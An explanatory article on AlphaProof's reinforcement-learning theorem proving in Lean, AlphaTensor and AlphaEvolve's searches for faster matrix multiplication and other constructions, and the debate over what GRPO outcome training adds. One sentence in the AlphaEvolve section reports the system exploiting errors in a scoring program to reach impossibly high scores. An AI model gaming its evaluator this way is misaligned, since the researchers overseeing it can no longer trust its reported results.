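The first line says that `n` is a natural number, and the symbol `⊢` marks the goal. A natural tactic here is induction, which proves a claim for 0 and then shows that if it holds for some number *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1. This tactic splits the goal in two:

```
⊢ Even (0 * (0 + 1))

k : ℕ
ih : Even (k * (k + 1))
⊢ Even ((k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1))
```

In the second goal, `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for *k*. A complete proof, using Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, looks like this:

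```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    have h : (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1)
        = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) := by ring
    rw [h]
    exact ih.add (even_two_mul (k + 1))
```

The tactic `simp` proves the first goal, since zero times anything is zero, which is even. For the second goal, `have` establishes that (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2) equals *k*(*k* + 1) + 2(*k* + 1), and `rw` rewrites the goal in that form. The last line proves that this sum is even, because the first part is even by assumption, the second is twice a whole number, and the sum of two even numbers is even.

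*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this process as a one-player game. The state is the position and a tactic is a move. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. When a goal splits, AlphaProof has to prove every part, and the score for the split is the score of its longest branch. In the example, the first branch takes one tactic and the second takes three, so the split scores −3 and the whole proof scores −4. If the branches were added together, the whole proof would score −5. Hubert and colleagues use the longest branch to encourage AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

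### Searching for tactics

AlphaProof's proof network has 3 billion weights. Much like AlphaGo Zero's network, it takes the state as input and produces two outputs, a set of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take.

AlphaProof's network was first trained to imitate about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to copy about 300,000 individual steps, called tactics, from the human proofs in Mathlib. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof did not learn from scratch, because a network with random weights would almost never write a valid tactic.

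AlphaProof's search chooses tactics with nearly the same formula that AlphaGo Zero used to choose moves. It gives each tactic a value between 0 and 1, which is 0.99 raised to one less than the estimated number of steps left, counting the tactic itself. A tactic that finishes the proof has a value of 1, one with three steps left has 0.98, and one with fifty left has about 0.61.

Mathematics required other changes. A Go program can list every legal move, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so the network samples six at a time and Lean rejects those that fail. The search samples more tactics at states it visits often. When a goal has split into parts, the search works first on the unproved part that looks hardest, since proving the easy part is no use if the hard part can't be proved. AlphaProof has no opponent to answer, so it never has to commit to a move. It keeps growing the same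 tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

### Eighty million problems

AlphaProof also needed a supply of suitably difficult problems. People have written millions of mathematics problems in ordinary language but few in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used autoformalisation, which automatically translates ordinary-language problems into Lean, on a huge scale.

AlphaProof's developers began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand, and trained a Gemini model to translate more. To improve the model, they had it translate problems for which they already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. They added successful translations to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. On a test of 50 olympiad problems, the final model translated 60 per cent correctly at the first attempt, ranging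 from 81 per cent in algebra to 33 per cent in combinatorics.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because Hubert and colleagues kept several versions of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm to training. Suppose the original problem is to prove that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even, and the translator writes *n*(*n* + 2) instead. The new claim is false, since 1 × 3 = 3 is odd, but AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it. A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants to know whether AlphaProof has solved the original problem.

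Producing the problems took about 100,000 TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The main training afterwards, in which the system learned to solve them, took about 80,000.

### The training loop

During the main training, a program called the matchmaker picks a statement and assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. AlphaProof searches until it succeeds or uses up its search budget. Lean checks the result, and the network then trains only on the successful attempts, learning to predict their tactics and the number of steps remaining at each point.

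The matchmaker chooses problems to keep training at a suitable difficulty, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. Hubert and colleagues give a weight of 1 to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. The weight drops to 0.1 if AlphaProof keeps failing, and to 0.001 once it has proved the statement twelve times in a row. The matchmaker never again selects a statement that AlphaProof has disproved. If AlphaProof has recently failed to solve a statement, it gets a larger search budget for the next attempt.

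AlphaProof's network also learns by imitation, as in expert iteration, but of its own attempts it copies only the ones that Lean accepted. This training data improves as AlphaProof does, whereas AlphaGeometry's model learned from solutions produced by an engine that stayed the same. A tenth of every AlphaProof training batch still comes from Mathlib, a library of human-written proofs.

The results help answer whether search with a model trained only to copy could match AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues saved versions of AlphaProof at different stages of training and gave them different amounts of search. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations, and earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This is better evidence than AlphaGo Zero's match against the human-trained network, because that match didn't vary the amount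 of search. However, the copying model that AlphaProof started from was trained on only 300,000 steps of Lean. A model trained to copy far more formal mathematics might have needed less outcome training.

### Practicing for one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time training. A Gemini model writes variations on the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. For the claim about *n*(*n* + 1), it might propose the special case in which *n* is already even, or the stronger claim that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) is divisible by 6. The model then writes variations on the promising ones, for up to fifteen rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total.

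AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on these variations and the original. It can solve some of the easier versions first and work up to harder ones. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice that students who are stuck should try a related problem first.

They measured the effect on three sets of competition problems. miniF2F contains high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and the PutnamBench test set contains 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

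| Method | Computing time per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time training | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With test-time training | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time training added about 15 percentage points on the two harder sets, but it used a thousand times as much computing power as the 12-hour search. The table has no results for plain search with 50 or 500 TPU days, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the method rather than the extra computing power.

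The best earlier result on the PutnamBench problems was 5.3 per cent, by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. AlphaProof was weak in combinatorics, solving only 20 per cent of the IMO problems in that subject even with the largest compute budget, compared with 73 per cent in algebra and 76 per cent in number theory.

### The 2024 olympiad

Past problems are an imperfect test because a model may have read discussions of them during its early training. Hubert and colleagues kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data, but they acknowledge that the data may have included some solutions in ordinary language. The 2024 olympiad avoided this risk because the team froze AlphaProof's main training before the organizers released the questions.

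Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to express that their first attempts failed, and translating it took more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Some problems, such as "find all functions with this property", ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof searched for ten minutes to try to refute each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98 per cent for Problem 2, but only 7 per cent for Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

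AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the system took 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions by the official rules and gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42.

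That score is at the top of the silver-medal range, one point short of gold. As far as Hubert and colleagues know, no AI system had reached medal level at the IMO before, but the performance wasn't superhuman. Fifty-eight of the 609 contestants scored higher. The contestants also read the problems themselves and had nine hours in total, while the system took several days.

### What AlphaProof's proofs look like

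AlphaGeometry's proofs are fairly easy to follow because the engine's rules resemble the steps in a school textbook. AlphaProof's can be very hard to read. In Hubert and colleagues' published samples, AlphaProof gives variables names such as `and`, and its solution to a calculus problem includes a case in which there are no real numbers. Training rewarded it for using few tactics, not for clarity.

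Hubert and colleagues describe other limits. Most university research groups probably can't train at this scale, and spending days on a single problem is slow. Competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians often have to invent new ones and decide which questions are worth asking. Lean doesn't reward choosing a definition that turns out to be useful.

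## How did AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve find new algorithms?

DeepMind has used two different systems to look for faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor (2022) trained a network for this one task by reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve (2025) used general language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, without retraining the models. Matrix multiplication is therefore a useful test of how far search can get with a frozen model.

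### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw 3D graphics and to run neural networks. When a computer multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices A and B, each entry of the answer C combines a row of A with a column of B:

*c*₁₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂

C has four entries, and each takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method uses eight. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven:

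```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11             c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)             c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)             c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

For example, if the top row of A is 1, 2 and the second column of B is 6, 8, the ordinary method gives *c*₁₂ = 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. In Strassen's method, m3 is 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and m5 is (1 + 2) × 8 = 24, which also add up to 22.

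Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, but it still saves work on large matrices because its formulas also apply when the entries are blocks of numbers. For example, a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix can be cut into four 1,000-by-1,000 blocks. Adding two such blocks takes a million additions, whereas multiplying them the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, so avoiding one block multiplication saves more work than many extra block additions create.

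Each of the seven block multiplications can use Strassen's method again. Two levels multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In general, if a method for 4-by-4 matrices uses *R* multiplications, making the matrices four times as wide takes *R* times as many multiplications. Multiplying two *N*-by-*N* matrices then takes *N* to the power log₄ *R* multiplications. The last column below uses six levels of each method, since 4,096 is 4⁶.

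| Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (ordinary method) | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| 49 (Strassen, twice) | 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion |
| 47 | 2.777 | 10.8 billion |

Going from 49 to 48 saves 2 per cent on a 4-by-4 matrix but 12 per cent on a 4,096-by-4,096 one.

### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. The board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers, that records which products belong in which entries of the answer. For 2-by-2 matrices, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, of which eight contain 1 and the rest contain 0. For example, the cell for *a*₁₁, *b*₁₂ and *c*₁₂ contains 1 because *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ is part of *c*₁₂.

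Each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm. The player chooses a weighted sum of entries from A, a weighted sum of entries from B, and the entries of C that receive the product. The game then subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the table. When every cell is 0, the moves together produce exactly the right products, so every finished game is a correct algorithm.

Good moves are hard to recognize. Strassen's m3 multiplies *a*₁₁ by *b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂ and adds the result to *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₂. As an opening move, it clears one cell of the table but puts nonzero numbers in three cells that were already 0, and later moves have to cancel them.

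AlphaTensor plays this game with a version of AlphaZero's network and tree search. It loses one point for each move and more points if it runs out of moves before clearing the table. Most of the interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, so the network samples some instead of rating them all.

AlphaTensor had no human algorithms to copy, but it learned partly by imitation. Breaking a table down into a few moves is hard, but a program can easily build a table with a known solution by picking moves at random and adding up their contributions. AlphaGeometry's training problems were similarly generated from random diagrams. AlphaTensor's network learned to copy the solutions to these random tables while also learning from its own games. Fawzi and colleagues found that the mixture worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random tables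 had different properties from the real ones.

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and found one for 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications. That method only works modulo 2, a kind of arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A method that leaves an unwanted 2*ab* behind can still work modulo 2, where 2*ab* is zero, but not in ordinary arithmetic. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 methods for 4-by-4 matrices that use 49 multiplications, but none that use fewer. It improved the record for some other sizes, for example from 80 multiplications to 76 for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one.

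AlphaTensor's game suits matrix multiplication very well but doesn't transfer easily to other problems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end in this respect.

### AlphaDev and FunSearch

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system from 2023, applied the same approach to sorting. Each move in its game added one machine instruction to a program, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. It found slightly shorter routines for sorting three or five numbers, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines.

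FunSearch, also from 2023, replaced the specially trained player with a language model. The model wrote new versions of a short Python function, a verifier scored them, and the best versions went into the next prompt as examples. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which resemble a puzzle in the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three options, and three cards match if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards with no matching triple. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features, the largest known cap set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

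### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can change hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and needs only thousands of samples from its language model instead of millions.

The user supplies a starting program, with comments marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. The user also supplies an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.

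At the start of each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper. The language model can also generate instructions for these prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

The language model replies with an edit to the parent program. A simplified edit might look like this:

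```
- step = 0.10 * gradient
+ step = 0.05 * gradient + small_random_noise()
```

For this job, Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplies many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and supplies fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests and move on to harder ones only if the program does well, so bad edits waste little time. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, so it can use around 100 hours of computing on a single evaluation.

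AlphaEvolve adds the new program and its scores to the database. If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be variations on one idea. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve combines two older methods. One sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, and the other keeps several populations that develop mostly separately. A mediocre program with an unusual idea can then survive long enough for a later edit to make it useful.

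AlphaEvolve does not update its language models' weights during the search. It stores anything it discovers about a problem in its database and passes this information to the models only through their prompts.

### Finding the 48-multiplication method

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a program that searches for multiplication methods and asked it to improve that program rather than write down a method directly.

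The starting program uses gradient descent, a standard technique. It sets the number of multiplications, gives each one random weights, measures how far the result is from the correct table, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It can get stuck or settle on weights that are only approximately right, such as 0.4987.

Some of AlphaEvolve's edits add random noise, which can help the program escape a dead end. Others add a penalty that pulls the weights towards whole numbers and halves. Novikov and colleagues describe a version that took 15 successive edits. To score a program, the evaluator runs it from many random starts and records the fewest multiplications it reaches and how often it reaches that number. The evaluator also rounds the weights to whole numbers or halves, so a method counts only if it is exactly right.

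| Matrices multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 and 3-by-3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3-by-4 and 4-by-7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4-by-4 and 4-by-4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4-by-5 and 5-by-6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5-by-5 and 5-by-5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. For 4-by-4 matrices, it found the first algorithm in this setting that needs fewer multiplications than Strassen's 1969 method, which uses 49.

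AlphaEvolve and AlphaTensor were searching for slightly different things, so AlphaEvolve's better result doesn't by itself show that a frozen model with search beats a network trained for the job. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers, which have the form *x* + *yi* with *i*² = −1. AlphaTensor chose its weights from a short list of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2, so it could not have found this method.

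### How much is one multiplication worth?

Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications did exist before AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. One uses a trick that the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

The right-hand side has more multiplications, but *a*₁*a*₂ can be reused across a whole row of the answer and *b*₁*b*₂ down a whole column. For 4-by-4 matrices, the trick takes 32 multiplications for the entries and 16 for the shared products, which also makes 48. However, it relies on *b*₂*a*₂ equalling *a*₂*b*₂, which holds for numbers but not for blocks, because the order matters when multiplying matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't be applied to blocks within blocks, so the savings don't build up as the matrices grow.

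Davis doubts that AlphaEvolve's method has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he estimates that for matrices of ordinary numbers the 48 multiplications become between 50 and 144. Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers, which answers this objection. Davis also points out that the exponent of 2.792 is far above the best that theorists had reached, about 2.37, although their methods are completely impractical.

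### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time, which researchers call an ablation.

| Component removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time |
| Background in the prompt | Left out information specific to the problem |
| Evolving instructions | Didn't let the model improve its own prompts |
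| Editing the whole program | Changed only the part that measures error |
| Large model | Used a single small model |

Each of these changes made the results on matrix multiplication clearly worse, averaged over three runs. The researchers also tried the first two on a second problem, with the same outcome.

The test without evolution matters most for the argument about frozen models. It amounts to asking the same model the same question many times and keeping the best answer, which is the simplest way to raise coverage. AlphaEvolve did better on the same computing budget because each prompt could build on earlier successes. The results with the small model suggest that a better model also improves the search.

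### Searching for a search program

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Davis complained that the method was hard to evaluate because they had described only the problems with improved results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) answered much of this complaint in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* by reporting on 67 problems, including the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote the paper.

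The goal in most of these problems is to find an object with the best possible score. In the kissing problem, for example, the object is an arrangement of balls around a central ball of the same size, and the score is the number of balls that touch it without overlapping. In three dimensions, the maximum is 12.

A language model can generate the object itself, such as a list of positions, or a program that builds the object, as FunSearch did. Generating a program works well for objects with a neat pattern, because a short program can describe them. But a language model takes a long time to write each program, and a conventional search could test a huge number of arrangements in that time.

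AlphaEvolve's "search mode" gets around this by asking the language model for a program that searches. Each program starts from the best object so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. One answer from the language model can then lead to millions of attempts, each needing little compute. The programs that do best early in a run make big, rough changes, while those that do best later make fine adjustments.

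Georgiev and colleagues learned the value of this from the first problem they tried, where they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly. The results were poor, and AlphaEvolve eventually exploited errors in their scoring program to get impossibly high scores.

The mathematicians also used AlphaEvolve in a "generalizer mode", which looks for one program that works for every size of a problem. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general pattern for sets of points in a finite grid. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, wrote a proof that the pattern worked, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

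### Results on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result for most of the 67 problems, improved it for several and fell short on others.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| An autocorrelation problem, about combining a function with itself (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
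| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, with an expert's help |
| An uncertainty principle from Fourier analysis (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, proved optimal | 1.5080 |

Some of these improvements are tiny. The best known upper bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions is 868, so raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 closes very little of the gap. Davis adds that the work behind the earlier record of 592 seems more interesting mathematically, since one of the two papers reached that number by studying symmetry.

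AlphaEvolve needed human help to beat the record on the difference bases problem. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6, since 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. The score is the square of the set's size divided by *n*, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover everything up to 6,166, and scored 2.6571. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a known construction called a Singer difference set.

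Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. On another problem, AlphaEvolve kept finding mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a better one was possible, without explaining how to build it. It immediately started finding better ones. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

They say that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. Both could be true, since people may be able to write down a problem quickly but take much longer to learn how to write it down well.

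The choice of score matters for the same reason. For the kissing problem, the researchers fixed the number of balls and added up how much each pair overlapped, rather than just counting the balls that fit, so that the score would show when an arrangement was getting closer to working. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems with a smooth score like this and sometimes struggled on others. They conclude that it is good at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to look for, but they don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

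### Other systems catch up

Other researchers have matched or beaten many of these results. For example, Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the record on a second autocorrelation problem from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and that Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. The AlphaEvolve researchers ran their system for several more hours and reached 0.961.

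Programmers have also built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. AlphaEvolve's results therefore don't seem to depend on anything that only Google has.

They may not depend much on the details of the evolutionary loop either. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets. None was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full OpenEvolve method came last.

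AgentDiscover drops the fixed loop and lets the language model decide which earlier attempts to look at, what experiments to run and when to change direction. In one test, the goal was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible, using Claude Opus 5 and a $100 budget. AgentDiscover got down to 960 cycles, while the best of four other systems reached 1,098. On eleven other tasks, it did at least as well as every competing system that used the same model. Most of these results come from single runs, so the small differences may be luck.

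### What do the edits change?

A higher score doesn't show where the improvement came from. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, covering more than 10,000 programs. It uses a language model to sort the edits into nine types and checks a sample against human judgments.

The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing numbers in a program without changing its method, such as replacing a step size of 0.10 with 0.05. Edits that changed the program's structure or brought in an outside software library were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30 per cent of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

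Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much ordinary tuning could achieve without a language model writing new code. They took programs from partway through the mathematical runs, had a language model identify the adjustable numbers, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings for each program. For 13 of 15 programs, tuning matched or beat the run's final result. One run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, but tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

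This suggests that the language model often contributes most early on, when it finds a good structure, and that much of the later work is tuning that a conventional program could do. But AlphaEvolve wasn't one of the four systems studied, and 100 rounds is short compared with the thousands of samples AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve's edits to the matrix program did include structural changes, such as the penalty that favors whole numbers and halves.

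### What a frozen model can and can't do

The third premise of the argument for training beyond imitation was that search with a model that only imitates either can't beat the best human results or costs far more. AlphaEvolve shows that a system can beat human records without training a model on the problem, which weakens the case for building a specially trained system such as AlphaTensor for each new problem. The search can also be cheap. Georgiev and colleagues used a small model to beat the published record on the autocorrelation problem in the table above for a few dollars, although the same model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

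AlphaEvolve doesn't refute the premise, though, because its models weren't trained only to imitate text. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, commercial models that Google had trained with rewards after they learned to predict text. The models were frozen while AlphaEvolve used them, but some of their skill at improving code may have come from the earlier reward training.

FunSearch is a better test in this respect because its language models were much closer to pure imitation. Novikov and colleagues describe them as fairly small and trained only on code, yet FunSearch still beat the record for cap sets. It needed millions of samples where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, which fits the premise that training on rewards makes search more efficient. But AlphaEvolve also had larger models, longer prompts and more freedom to edit, so this comparison doesn't show how much training on rewards reduces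 the number of samples needed. A fair test would run the same search with a base model and with the same model after outcome training, on equal budgets.

Even a clear win for the base model would cover only part of mathematics. AlphaEvolve looks for objects, and a better object can prove that a record is beatable but usually can't prove that the new record is the best possible. For example, finding 593 balls that fit around a central ball in 11 dimensions doesn't rule out fitting 594, which would take a separate proof.

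## Does training on checked answers create new abilities?

Google had trained AlphaEvolve's models on rewards. How much that mattered depends on whether the training taught the models to solve problems that were beyond them or only reduced the number of attempts they needed to solve problems they could already solve. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these such training does. If it only reduces the number of attempts needed, a developer could skip outcome training and pay for more attempts instead.

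### One step of outcome training

A common method of outcome training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use it to train models that write Lean proofs. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each answer a reward *r*, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

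*A* = (*r* − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model then answers other problems, and the process repeats.

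Scoring each answer against its group's average adjusts for the problem's difficulty. If seven of the eight answers pass, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also makes any pointless detour in it more likely. Kim and Yun reduce this problem by using Lean's error messages to find the first tactic that fails. Their method beat training on the final verdict alone in most of their tests.

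GRPO also has two ways to discourage large changes to the model. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, often at a change of about 20 per cent. The other, which some developers leave out, is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. Simple programs checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly, and whether the reasoning was in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

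R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model mixed languages within an answer, probably because its base model had learned from both English and Chinese text. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. DeepSeek then used outcome training with an added reward for sticking to one language, and after that trained the model to copy about 800,000 selected examples. A final round of training also rewarded answers people would prefer. The more usable model therefore needed more imitation than R1-Zero.

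R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without first being trained to copy worked solutions. But its base model had already read a vast amount of human writing, which surely included a lot of mathematics, so its success is compatible with either view of what outcome training does.

### Reweighting the base model

A short calculation shows why many researchers doubt that outcome training adds anything new. Suppose training looks for the model with the highest value of

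average reward − *β* × distance from the base model

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how many times more likely the trained model makes its answers than the base model did. It takes the logarithm of that ratio for each answer and averages over the answers the trained model gives.

The best possible model under this rule is the base model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If *b*(*y*) is the base model's probability of writing answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, the new probability is

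*b*(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by *e*^(1/*β*), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales.

For example, take a problem that the base model solves 0.5 per cent of the time:

| Penalty *β* | Success rate of the best model | Distance from the base model |
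|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5.2 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 5.3 |

The base model's success rate, *p*, is 0.005 here. As the penalty approaches zero, wrong answers disappear and each correct answer becomes 1/*p*, or 200, times as likely. The trained model's answers then have the same distribution as answers sampled from the base model with the failures discarded. Its distance from the base model is log(1/*p*), which here is the natural log of 200, or about 5.3 nats.

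The base model can also solve this problem with more attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99.3 per cent. In this idealized case, outcome training reduces the number of attempts needed but makes no new answer possible. It also leaves the relative frequencies of correct answers unchanged. If the base model writes a routine proof nine times as often as an ingenious one, so does the trained model.

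However, the formula doesn't settle the dispute, partly because "possible" is a weak standard. A language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so a base model that ran for long enough would write a proof of every provable theorem. A more useful standard is whether it would do so within a realistic number of attempts. If the base model's success rate is one in a million, the ideal trained model is only 13.8 nats away from it, but the base model needs about a million attempts per success.

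This rarity also makes training difficult. If the model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, about 96 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing from them. If it succeeds one time in a million, it almost never receives a reward.

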